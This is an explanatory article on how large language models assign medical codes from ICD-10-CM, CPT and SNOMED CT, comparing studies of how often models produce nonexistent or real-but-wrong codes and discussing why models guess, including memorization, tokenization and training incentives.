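# Invented and wrong codes when AI models assign medical codes: abstention, retrieval and calibrated confidence

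## What does it mean to answer from a fixed list of codes?

Medical coding turns a patient's clinical record into short codes from an official list. If a discharge summary reads "hypertension, chronic kidney disease stage 4", a coder enters I12.9 and N18.4. Insurers, statisticians and researchers then work mostly from the codes. Hospitals employ trained staff to do this work, which researchers have been trying to automate for decades. In recent years, many have turned to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

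Each official list is a closed code set, meaning a finite list that its owner issues in dated versions. Anyone can look up whether a code is on the list, but a lookup can't show whether the code is right for the record. Trained coders reading the same record often disagree about which code is right. A language model can therefore give a code that isn't on the list, which a simple program would catch, or a listed code that is wrong for the record, which only an expert reading the record would notice.

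### The lists

ICD-10-CM is the list of codes that all US health care settings use to report diagnoses. It is an American adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. ICD-10-CM has over 70,000 codes, according to *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), owned by the American Medical Association (AMA), covers what clinicians do, such as office visits, operations, scans and laboratory tests. It has over ten thousand codes, each five characters long. Hospitals report inpatient procedures with another list, ICD-10-PCS, which has 79,256 codes according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists.

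Clinicians' software uses SNOMED CT to store findings, diseases and procedures in the electronic record, in far more detail than a bill needs. It holds several hundred thousand concepts, each with a long numeric identifier. The last digit of the identifier is a check digit computed from the digits before it, so software can catch most typing errors without consulting the list. However, a number can pass the check and still belong to no concept.

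ICD-10-CM is a hierarchy of categories, subcategories and codes. Its rules come from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large federal insurance programs, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Their *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) define a category as having three characters, a subcategory as having four or five, and a code as the last level of subdivision, with three to seven. An example of a seven-character code is S72.141D, a displaced intertrochanteric fracture of the right femur at a follow-up visit, healing routinely. Only codes may go on a claim, but a string's form doesn't show whether it is a complete code. I10, essential hypertension, is complete because nothing sits below it. I12, hypertensive chronic kidney disease, also has three characters but is only a heading, because I12.0 and I12.9 sit below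 it. HCC Buddy's *I12*, a reference page built from the official files, marks it as nonbillable for the current year.

The lists also change. The 2027 edition of ICD-10-CM took effect on October 1, 2026, and ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* counts 190 new codes, 30 deleted ones and four revisions. HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM Code Changes* (2026) compared the official files and found that 15 of the 30 deleted codes had disappeared, while the other 15 were still in the book but could no longer go on a claim. For example, M72.2 was a complete code for plantar fascial fibromatosis until the end of September, but coders must now add a fifth character for the foot, M72.21 for the right and M72.22 for the left. CPT changes every January, and the 2027 edition brings 299 new codes, 74 revisions and 80 deletions. CMS and NCHS also reissue the guidelines each year, sometimes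 with an update in April. Whether a code exists therefore depends on the edition, and a model that learned its codes from older text can write one that used to be correct.

### How a coder works

Take a record that documents hypertension and stage 4 chronic kidney disease, and says nothing about whether one caused the other.

The coder reads the whole record, then looks up the main term, "hypertension", in the Alphabetic Index, which maps terms to codes. CMS and NCHS forbid starting anywhere else, which they say leads to errors. The index does not always give the full code, so the coder verifies and completes it in the Tabular List, the structured list of codes. Skyscape's *Hypertensive diseases (I10-I1A)*, a copy of the relevant pages, shows only two codes under I12: I12.0 for stage 5 or end-stage kidney disease, and I12.9 for stages 1 to 4 or an unspecified stage. Stage 4 disease is therefore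 coded I12.9. That code carries an instruction to use an additional code for the stage, from N18.1 to N18.4 or N18.9, which here is N18.4. Vero's *I12.9 ICD-10-CM Code* confirms that the instruction remains in the 2027 edition.

I12 is the correct code even though the doctor never wrote that the hypertension damaged the kidneys. The classification's index links the two conditions with the word "with", and the guidelines require coders to treat conditions linked this way as related unless the record clearly states otherwise. A coder who matched the word "hypertension" to its most obvious entry would wrongly pick I10. That code would have been right if the doctor had written that the kidney disease was unrelated to the hypertension.

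The coder must also put the codes in order. For an inpatient stay, the principal diagnosis goes first. CMS and NCHS define it as the condition found, after study, to be "chiefly responsible for occasioning the admission". Other conditions follow if they affected the patient's care, for instance by requiring treatment, tests or a longer stay. In the example pair, I12.9 comes before N18.4 because the guidelines make the N18 code secondary. If pneumonia brought the patient in, the pneumonia code would normally come before both.

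Some of the rules depend on facts outside the sentence the coder is reading. If a hospital inpatient is discharged with "probable" pneumonia, the coder reports pneumonia as if it were established. The coder must not do this for a clinic patient, and reports the cough or fever instead. If the documentation conflicts, the coder asks the doctor. If it only lacks detail, the coder can use a less specific code, such as N18.9 for chronic kidney disease of unspecified stage. Under the guidelines, it is inappropriate to pick a more specific code that the record does not support.

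Even with all of this, the rules can conflict. AHA Coding Clinic's *Chronic Kidney Disease in a Patient with Hypertension Associated with Diabetes* (2026), from the American Hospital Association's advice journal for coders, considers a patient who has stage 3b kidney disease with no stated cause and hypertension that the doctor attributes to diabetes. The presumption that hypertension and kidney disease are linked leads to I12, while the rule for hypertension due to another disease leads to I15. An "Excludes1" note says that these two codes should not appear together.

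### Scoring a list versus writing a string

Before language models, most research systems for coding were classifiers. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual set-up as a multi-label problem, in which one document can have any number of labels out of thousands. The program scores every code on the list it was built with and outputs those that score above a threshold. It cannot output I12.7 if I12.7 is not on its list.

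A classifier that chooses from a fixed list also cannot produce valid codes that are missing from that list. In *Enhancing LLM Medical Coding with Structured External Knowledge*, Gan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with a leading classifier called PLM-ICD. PLM-ICD's training data contained about 16,000 distinct codes, roughly a fifth of ICD-10-CM. It could not assign any of the other codes, even when a record plainly called for one.

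A language model writes its answer as text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of codes. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. It might write I12.9 as "I", "12", "." and "9". After "I12.", it can write "7" as well as "9". A good model will give "9" a much higher probability because that is what followed in its training data, but nothing in the procedure checks the code book. The same freedom lets the model write a rare code that no classifier trained on hospital data can output, which is partly why Gan and colleagues chose generation.

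### Three errors and how to count them

The example record requires two codes, I12.9 and N18.4. There are three ways to get it wrong.

A **nonexistent code** is an output that is not in the version of the code set the model was told to use. For example, I12.7 looks like its neighbors, but the tabular list has no codes between I12.0 and I12.9.

An **unsupported code** is a real code that the record does not justify. I10 is in the current edition and HCC Buddy lists it as billable, but it is wrong for this patient.

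A **missing code** is one that the record requires and the output lacks. An answer of I12.9 alone omits the stage.

Researchers usually score answers with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of assigned codes that are right. Recall is the share of required codes that the output contains. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which falls toward the lower of the two when they differ. For the example record:

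| Output | What went wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I12.9, N18.4 | nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| I12.9 | N18.4 missing | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| I12.9, N18.4, I10 | I10 unsupported | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| I10, N18.4 | I10 unsupported, I12.9 missing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| I12.7, N18.4 | I12.7 nonexistent, I12.9 missing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows have identical scores, although a lookup would reject I12.7 and accept I10, so F1 alone cannot distinguish an invented code from a misapplied one. Some evaluations remove invented codes before scoring. The program that Wang and colleagues use to read model outputs discards invalid codes, so in their set-up the last row would contain only N18.4, with a precision of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The model that invented a code would then score higher than the one that picked a real but wrong code. Discarding invalid codes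 is reasonable in a study of which correct codes a model can find, but high precision in such a study is not evidence that the model invents no codes.

These scores also ignore the order of the codes. An answer that puts N18.4 ahead of I12.9 breaks the sequencing rule but still gets 100% on all of them. Gan and colleagues point out that MDACE, a widely used set of professionally coded records, does not mark the order, although hospitals need it to get paid.

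A score over many records can be a micro or a macro average. A micro average pools all code occurrences, so common codes dominate it. A macro average computes the score for each distinct code and then weights the codes equally. Suppose one code occurs 99 times in a test set and a system finds it every time, while another occurs once and the system misses it. Micro recall is then 99%, while macro recall is 50%. Real data have a few very common diagnoses and many rare ones, so the gap between the averages can be large. On one set of hospital records coded in the older ICD-9-CM, Wang and colleagues measured a micro F1 of 59.7% and a macro F1 of 28.3% for PLM-ICD.

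### Confidence, abstention and deferral

Precision and recall give every answer the same weight, however confident the system is in it. A system can attach a confidence score to each code, and calibration is how closely those scores match how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the codes given with 80% confidence are correct. Abstention means that the model declines to give a code. Deferral means that the surrounding system passes a case to a human because a confidence score is below a threshold.

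An "unspecified" code such as N18.9 is a definite answer, not an abstention, and it is wrong if the record gives the stage of the kidney disease. Recall does not credit abstentions, so a model that withholds N18.4 because it is unsure loses as much recall as one that overlooked the disease.

### What a wrong code costs

Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals for most inpatient stays by sorting each stay into a payment group. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) has an index that links diagnosis codes to the groups they help define, as principal or secondary diagnoses. The code I12.0 is one digit away from the right answer in the example. RapidClaims, a coding-software vendor, lists I12.0 in the 2026 edition as a "complication or comorbidity" when it is a secondary diagnosis, and that status can move a stay into a better-paid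 group. A hospital that reports I12.0 for a stage 4 patient may therefore collect money it is not owed.

A hospital that is paid for a code the patient's record doesn't support may have to return the money. Federal law requires adherence to the coding guidelines, and auditors compare the codes on paid claims with the underlying records. Nonexistent codes seldom reach an audit because claims software can reject them on receipt. An unsupported code passes that check and can go unnoticed until an audit. Missing codes tend to cost the hospital money because it isn't paid for conditions it treated.

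Medical codes are still used after billing. Ji and colleagues list public health surveillance, research and clinical decisions among their uses, and note that a diagnosis code often triggers an automated care pathway. Health systems also use codes to measure how many patients with a given illness received appropriate care. A patient coded I10 instead of I12.9 is left out of every count of hypertensive kidney disease that relies on category I12. Because I10 is a valid code, checking the data against the official list will not reveal the error.

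## How often do models write codes that do not exist?

Studies report that anywhere from 0% to 70% of a model's answers are codes that do not exist, depending on the model, the code set and the counting method. In almost every test, though, wrong answers were more often real codes than invented ones.

### Recalling a code from its description

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) ran the largest count in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, though the models they tested are now outdated. They collected every distinct billing code that New York's Mount Sinai Health System had recorded in a year: 15,950 from ICD-10-CM, 3,673 from CPT, and 7,697 from ICD-9-CM, the older diagnosis list that US hospitals used until 2015. They gave each model the standard description of a code and asked it to return the code.

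The models had no patient record to interpret, so the test measured only how well they had memorized the list. They also had no code book or search tool, though human coders work with one.

In December 2023 Soroush and colleagues queried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama2-70b Chat. GPT-4 did best, returning the right code for 45.9% of ICD-9-CM descriptions, 33.9% of ICD-10-CM descriptions and 49.8% of CPT descriptions. Nonexistent codes made up 2.9% of its wrong answers for ICD-9-CM, 18.5% for ICD-10-CM and 6.1% for CPT.

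Those percentages leave out the right answers. To get the share of all answers, multiply by the error rate. GPT-4 was wrong on 10,492 of the 15,950 ICD-10-CM descriptions, or 65.8%, and 18.5% of 65.8% is about 12%. The same arithmetic for each list gives:

| Code set | Right code | Real but wrong code | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| ICD-10-CM | 34% | 54% | 12% |
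| CPT | 50% | 47% | 3% |

A program that rejects nonexistent codes would have removed about one in eight of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers. Of the remaining answers, 39% would have been correct, compared with 34% before filtering, and the other 61% would have been real codes for something else.

The 12% also depends on what counts as a code. Soroush and colleagues accepted any answer that appears in the Unified Medical Language System, a US government database of medical vocabularies that includes headings such as I12. Of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers, 12.7% were in the database but not on CMS's list of billable codes. A claims system would reject those too, which raises the unusable share of all its answers to about a fifth.

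Less accurate models did not always invent more codes. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched only 18.2% of the ICD-10-CM descriptions, about half of GPT-4's share, yet nonexistent codes made up 14% of its answers, close to GPT-4's 12%. Llama2 was the least accurate model, with 1.5% right, but it invented codes less often than Gemini Pro (30% of answers versus 36%). One reason is that a model can avoid inventing codes by repeating a few real ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave each of its wrong ICD-10-CM codes an average of 93.6 times, compared with 3.7 for GPT-4. For CPT, the most common wrong answer from nearly every model was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins. Because that code exists, a lookup would accept it even when the description has nothing to do with porphyrins.

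GPT-4's wrong answers were usually close to the right ones. About 87% of its wrong ICD-10-CM answers had at least three correct characters in a row, and the errors tended to start after the three characters that name the category. Two physicians graded a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes, weighted toward codes the hospital used often. Of GPT-4's 46 wrong codes in this sample, five meant the same as the right code and six were correct but too general. GPT-4 did far better on this sample than on the full list, with 75.5% of its codes right and about 3.5% nonexistent.

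A year earlier, the same group published a smaller test, *Assessing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Generating International Classification of Diseases Billing Codes* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2023). It drew 100 codes at random from each official list, including codes that a given hospital might never use. GPT-4 got 13% of the ICD-10-CM codes right, and 20% of its answers were codes that do not exist. On ICD-10-PCS, the inpatient procedure list, neither model got a single code right, and 61% of GPT-4's answers and 70% of GPT-3.5's did not exist. This is the one case where invented codes clearly outnumbered real but wrong ones.

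### Newer models on the same task

Nobody appears to have repeated this count on models from 2026. The closest is a side experiment by Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, an Amazon study. They joined the official descriptions of one to five randomly chosen ICD-10-CM codes and asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, for the codes. Its F1 was about 44% when they drew from the whole list and about 81% when they drew only from codes that occur in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records.

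If a model gives exactly one code per description, precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of descriptions it gets right. The 44% can therefore be roughly compared with the 13% that GPT-4 scored in 2023 on random codes from the whole list. That is a large improvement, but more than half the codes are still wrong, even though the model is given the official wording.

Cohen and colleagues did not count how many of the wrong codes were nonexistent, so their F1 does not measure how often the model invents codes. They attribute the low score to the step from description to code, where the model "hallucinates close-but-wrong codes", and give the example of M54.50 in place of M54.5. But M54.50 is a real code for low back pain of unspecified type, one of three longer codes that replaced M54.5, low back pain, in ICD-10-CM in October 2021. Their example is therefore a mismatch between editions.

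Training a model on the list of codes greatly improves its recall. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, trained GPT-4o mini and a Llama model on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions. The share of exact matches rose from under 1% to 97%, so at most 3% of the answers can have been codes that do not exist. After further training on varied wording, the share of exact matches was 69% on real clinical notes, where a model must also work out which codes the note supports.

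### Nonexistent identifiers in SNOMED CT

The most detailed count on recent models is for SNOMED CT, the terminology with long numeric identifiers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries. The models had to link each medical phrase, such as "hypertension" or "chest", to the identifier of its concept. The researchers then looked up every identifier the models gave in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

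Each model was tested in four settings. In the "oracle span" setting, the prompt listed the phrases and their positions, and the model only had to supply identifiers. In the "end-to-end" setting, the model also had to find the phrases and give their start and end positions in characters. Language models count characters badly, so the "mention" setting let the model name the phrase and its occurrence instead, for instance the third "hypertension" in the note. In the retrieval setting, the model found the phrases, software fetched the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose among them. Retrieval cut the rate of nonexistent identifiers almost to zero.

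Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the identifiers did not exist. The table shows the share of all outputs, with the share of distinct identifiers in brackets.

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle span | 14.3% (38.2%) | 13.6% (34.5%) | 19.3% (52.5%) |
| End-to-end | 12.2% (19.5%) | 13.6% (42.2%) | 18.8% (55.0%) |
| Mention | 13.6% (28.3%) | 10.9% (24.9%) | 17.8% (34.5%) |

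The bracketed figures are higher because models repeat real identifiers more than invented ones. Suppose a model writes 100 identifiers, 86 real and 14 invented. If the 86 real ones are repeats of 20 common concepts and the 14 invented ones are all different, then 14% of the outputs do not exist, but 41% of the distinct identifiers (14 of 34) do not exist. Born and colleagues use the bracketed figures in their conclusion that 20% to nearly 55% of the identifiers do not exist. The lower figures are better for estimating how many entries in a patient's record would fail a lookup.

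All three models invented identifiers more often in the oracle span setting than in the mention setting, which Born and colleagues call a paradox. The difference may come from the prompts. The oracle span prompt required an identifier for every phrase on the list, while the mention prompt let the model pick the phrases, so it could skip hard ones. The end-to-end figures are harder to interpret because the model was told to write a string of zeros if it was uncertain, and Born and colleagues do not state whether they counted the zeros as nonexistent identifiers.

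Models invented identifiers especially often for short laboratory abbreviations such as MCV, MCH and RDW, which are red blood cell measurements. For each model and setting, the researchers took the 100 phrases with the most invented identifiers and checked whether the reference answers linked the same phrase to a SNOMED CT concept anywhere. At least half of the phrases were linked to one, so the model had a valid answer available for them.

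Real but wrong identifiers were again more common than nonexistent ones. With the phrases supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the reference identifier 45% of the time, a different real one 41% of the time and a nonexistent one 14% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave the reference identifier 30% of the time, a different real one 56% of the time and a nonexistent one 14% of the time.

Those accuracy figures may be biased, because Born and most of the team work for emtelligent, a company that sells medical text software, and its product produced much of the reference annotation. They started from a public set of annotated summaries, ran the product over the same texts, and had a small Claude model filter out links it classified as wrong. They then merged the remaining links with the original annotations, giving the new ones priority where the two overlapped. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this favors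 their own system. It may also penalize a language model for choosing a broader or narrower concept than the product would. The count of nonexistent identifiers is much more reliable, because it comes from a lookup in the official release and doesn't depend on which concept was right.

### What a check digit catches

The last digit of a SNOMED CT identifier is a check digit, and only one of the ten possible values is correct for the digits before it. A made-up number with a random last digit therefore fails the check nine times out of ten.

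The Verhoeff algorithm sets the check digit. Working from right to left through the identifier, it uses one table to replace each digit according to its position and a second table to combine the new digit with the running result. The identifier is well formed only if the final result is 0. For 38341003, the identifier for hypertension, the running results are 3, 4, 9, 0, 1, 7, 6 and 0, so it passes. Changing the last digit to 4 gives 4, 0, 5, 1, 2, 8, 7 and 1, so 38341004 fails. Verhoeff designed the tables to catch any error in a single digit and any swap of two neighboring digits.

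Born and colleagues report that the check digit was wrong in over 99% of the invented identifiers in most settings. Their tables imply that 96% to 99% of the nonexistent identifiers were malformed across all models and settings without retrieval. In the mention setting, for example, 24.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's distinct identifiers were nonexistent and 24.8% were malformed. Their conclusion contradicts these tables by stating that only about a third of the invented identifiers break the format rules. That figure may be the malformed share of all distinct identifiers, which averages 36%.

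Random numbers would fail the check digit only 90% of the time. The higher failure rate suggests that many of the invented identifiers are close to real ones, since changing a single digit of a real identifier always makes it fail the check.

Some kinds of error get past the check digit:

- Retired codes. SNOMED CT keeps old concepts in its files and marks them inactive. Without retrieval, about 4% to 5% of the distinct identifiers were inactive. Born and colleagues seem to have left these out of the nonexistent rate, because well-formed identifiers make up too little of that rate to contain them. If so, the share of identifiers unfit for current use is a few points higher than the headline figures.
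- Codes from other extensions. Countries and companies add their own concepts to the international core of SNOMED CT. Even when Claude Opus 4.6 had the phrases supplied, its answers included identifiers that belong to Britain's National Health Service and to Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company. Such an identifier can be perfectly valid where it came from and missing from the edition a hospital uses. The models also made up about a dozen extensions that no organization has registered.

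GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from another vocabulary instead of SNOMED CT identifiers. For MCV it gave 787-2, which is the correct code in LOINC, a list of laboratory tests and other observations. This shows that the model had understood the abbreviation. It also gave 33728-7 for MCV, which is the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumor.

ICD-10-CM and CPT codes have no check digit, so an invented code can have a valid format. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested small open models on doctors' notes, and one answer was Z99.999W, which doesn't exist. It has the same pattern of letters and digits as the real fracture code S72.141D, so the error can be found only by checking the code list. The models identified the right diagnosis codes in three of 25 attempts.

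### No invented codes on surgical notes

*Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments*, a recent paper, reports a nonexistent-code rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment used 33 orthopedic procedure notes from public collections, and two surgeons labeled 28 of them with CPT codes. Each model coded every note three times with its reasoning set to the maximum, and a code counted only if it appeared in at least two of the three runs. The researchers then checked the resulting codes against the 2025 database.

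The models were still often wrong, with F1 scores of 65.9% for Claude, 62.1% for Gemini and 56.8% for GPT-5.2. In the accompanying data file, *HCPCS/CPT Code Analysis Report* (2025), the surgeons' labels contained 46 codes. Claude missed 16 of them and added 15 that the surgeons had not chosen. GPT-5.2 missed 21 and added 17.

The count of zero invented codes is based on only 128 codes across the three models on the labeled notes, so a true rate of 2% could still have produced no cases. The two-out-of-three rule also excludes invented codes that appear in only one run. One of GPT-5.2's runs on an infected shoulder replacement included 23999, which does not appear to be a CPT code (the code for an unlisted shoulder procedure is 23929). The other two runs did not include it, so it was not counted.

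The database check may have missed another invalid code in the file. Claude's final answer for a bunion operation included 28293, which was scored as correct because the surgeons had also chosen it. But according to Gemini's explanation in one of its runs on the same note, CPT deleted 28293 in 2017. If that is right, both Claude and the surgeons used a code that was about eight years out of date.

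Even so, the contrast with SNOMED CT is large, and several differences between the two experiments could explain it. Born and colleagues did not use extended reasoning, because it lowered accuracy in their trials. They also asked for an identifier for every medical phrase in a long document, whereas an operation usually needs only a few codes. The lists also differ in how many of the possible numbers are real codes. CPT has over ten thousand codes and there are 100,000 five-digit numbers, so a random guess would hit a real code about one time in ten. SNOMED CT has several hundred thousand concepts, but there are 90 million eight-digit numbers and many identifiers are longer, so a random guess would almost never hit a real one. A model that is equally unsure about both lists will therefore produce more nonexistent codes in SNOMED CT and more real but wrong ones in CPT.

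One of the notes describes surgery on an ankle broken in three places. All three models chose 27822 in all nine runs, while the surgeons chose 27766 and 27792. All three codes exist, so looking them up cannot show which are correct. The models' choice may well be correct, since 27822 is the code for open treatment of this kind of fracture.

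## Why do models invent codes instead of saying they do not know?

The code for hypertensive chronic kidney disease, I12.9, can't be worked out from the disease's name. A human coder looks it up, but a language model without a code book has to remember it. If it can't, its training still favors writing some code over saying it doesn't know. There is good evidence for this explanation. Tokenization, retired codes and demanding prompts probably make the problem worse, but the evidence for each is weaker.

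### Codes have to be memorized

Genes offer a useful test because each human gene has two official codes, a symbol that resembles its name and an arbitrary number. Tumor protein p53, for instance, has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998. *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when given the names of genes and asked for their codes, got 98.7% of the symbols and 8.5% of the numbers right.

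Another possible cause of that gap is that biologists write the symbols far more often than the numbers. The average symbol appeared in about 9,300 articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and the average number in about one. The team therefore also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 600 pairs of names and codes and tested it on 600 pairs left out of the training. They repeated this with two other lists of arbitrary identifiers, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which covers signs and symptoms of disease, and the Gene Ontology (GO), which covers what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. The table shows the share of pairs that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly after it.

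| Code to supply | Trained pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| GO identifier | 42.8% | 1.2% |
| HPO identifier | 20.7% | 0.2% |
| Gene number | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The model already knew about 80% of the symbols, so it had less room to improve on them. Even so, training on some symbols helped it with others, while training on arbitrary identifiers helped almost only with the ones it was trained on.

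ICD-10-CM is less arbitrary than these lists. A model that has learned that a final 1 often means the right side and a final 2 the left could infer M72.22 from M72.21. SNOMED CT identifiers have almost no patterns that a model could use this way.

### Why imitation leads to guessing

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, which adjusts it to give high probability to human-written text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this process leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors.

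Suppose a model has never seen the code for a rare disease. Words like "the code for this disease is" are nearly always followed by a code, and almost never by "I don't know". To predict this pattern well, the model should give "I don't know" little probability and spread the rest over plausible codes. When it generates an answer, it picks one of those codes, which is almost certainly wrong.

The proof compares writing statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. In the easier task, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is labelled true if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

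The model can make two kinds of mistake:

- It accepts a false statement. It must then have given that statement a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it.
- It rejects a true statement. It has then given that statement too little probability, and the missing probability has to go somewhere. Pretraining keeps the total for accepted statements about right, so the missing part goes to other rejected statements, nearly all of which are false.

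Adding up both kinds gives

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. V/E is tiny for codes, because each diagnosis has one right code and tens of thousands of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

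Suppose a model can recognize the right code for 90% of diagnoses and does no better than a coin flip on the other 10%. It gets 5% of the quiz wrong, so at least about 10% of the codes it writes will be wrong.

### Codes that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many codes a model has never seen. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

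Imagine a specialty with 300 codes, and training text that mentions a diagnosis together with its code 1,000 times:

| Times each code appears | Number of codes | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 50 | 850 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 125 | 0 |

Codes that appear once make up 100 of the 1,000 mentions, so about 10% of future mentions should involve a code that was not in the text. The model may well remember those 100 codes, but their number indicates how much it has not seen. If users ask about diagnoses as often as the text mentions them, the model will get about 10% wrong. If they ask about each of the 300 codes once, it will have no basis for answering on 125 of them, or 42%. Soroush and colleagues asked about each code once, which helps explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on their full list than on their sample of common codes.

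*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, derived a similar floor on errors. The 2025 version extends it to questions and to training text that sometimes reads "I don't know". It rests on several assumptions:

- Each answer is random and independent of the others, which is only partly true of ICD-10-CM.
- The training text is free of errors. Errors in the text would probably raise the rate further.
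- Questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text.
- The model's probabilities still match the training text, meaning that δ is small. This is typical after pretraining, but later training can change it.

The theorem also subtracts a margin for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of mentions. For 1,000 mentions the margin is about 240%, which is larger than the 10% floor and so removes it. The same happens with the real ICD-10-CM. At most about 70,000 codes can appear exactly once, so the guaranteed floor disappears when the text has more than roughly 400,000 mentions, and the web almost certainly has far more. The theorem therefore explains why a model guesses at codes it hasn't seen, but it does not give a minimum error rate for diagnosis codes.

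Invented codes are still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a table and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never make a false statement. Developers could train a model to behave more like that, but most tests of language models discourage it by giving no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Familiar beginnings and guessed endings

The theorem treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't predict whether a wrong code will be real or nonexistent. That depends partly on how models put codes together.

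Soroush and colleagues blame some of the errors on tokenization, which cuts a code into pieces regardless of what its characters mean. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes would split S72.141D, the fracture code, into "S", "72", ".", "141" and "D". Each digit in "141" narrows the diagnosis, but the model treats all three as one unit. The code for the left femur has "142" in the same place, and nothing in the two tokens shows that they share their first two digits.

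The beginning of a code also appears in the training text more often than the whole code. If a category contains ten codes and each appears once, the category's three characters appear ten times and each ending appears once. A model can therefore learn the beginning and still have to guess the ending. GPT-4's errors fit this pattern. In its wrong ICD-10-CM codes, the longest run of correct characters was most often three (42.1% of codes) or four (29.9%).

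A guessed ending is more likely to produce a nonexistent code when the category uses few of the possible endings. Only two codes begin with "I12.", so a random digit after the point would give a nonexistent code eight times out of ten. In a category that uses all ten digits, a random digit would always give a real code. Fewer than a fifth of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes did not exist, so it guessed better than randomly.

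This pattern does not show that tokenization is the cause. A model that processed codes one character at a time would also encounter beginnings more often than endings. Soroush and colleagues found that longer ICD-10-CM codes were harder to recall, but these codes also tend to be more specific and rarer.

*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B recalled HPO identifiers better if they began with three zeros, even after accounting for how widely each identifier was used. The researchers suggest that tokenizers split these identifiers more predictably. A simpler explanation is that three fixed zeros leave four digits to remember instead of seven. The effect was negligible for GO, which makes a general tokenization effect less likely.

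Tokenization matters in tasks such as counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. The letters it needed were in the question, but spelling out a disease's name does not reveal its code, so reasoning can't supply a code that the model never learned.

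### Rare codes and rare diseases

If codes have to be memorized, models should do worse on rare ones. Soroush and colleagues found that they did for nearly every model and code set. For ICD-9-CM and CPT, how often the hospital used a code predicted success better than the length of the code or of its description.

Born and colleagues found almost no link in SNOMED CT between how common a concept was and how often models invented an identifier for it. The correlation was −0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Models invented identifiers slightly more often for more specific concepts, those deeper in the hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.09. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor accounts for under 1% of the variation.

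The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. Soroush and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, while Born and colleagues compared nonexistent identifiers with all other answers, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives 80 right, 6 real but wrong and 14 nonexistent identifiers for 100 common concepts, and 20 right, 66 real but wrong and 14 nonexistent identifiers for 100 rare ones. Its accuracy is three quarters lower for the rare concepts, but it invents identifiers equally often for both.

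The studies also measured frequency differently. Born and colleagues counted how often their company's software found each concept in 100,000 discharge summaries. But doctors write "MCV" in a summary, not its SNOMED CT identifier, so a concept can be very common in hospital notes while its identifier is rare in the text that models learn from. This would explain why everyday blood test abbreviations led to so many invented identifiers.

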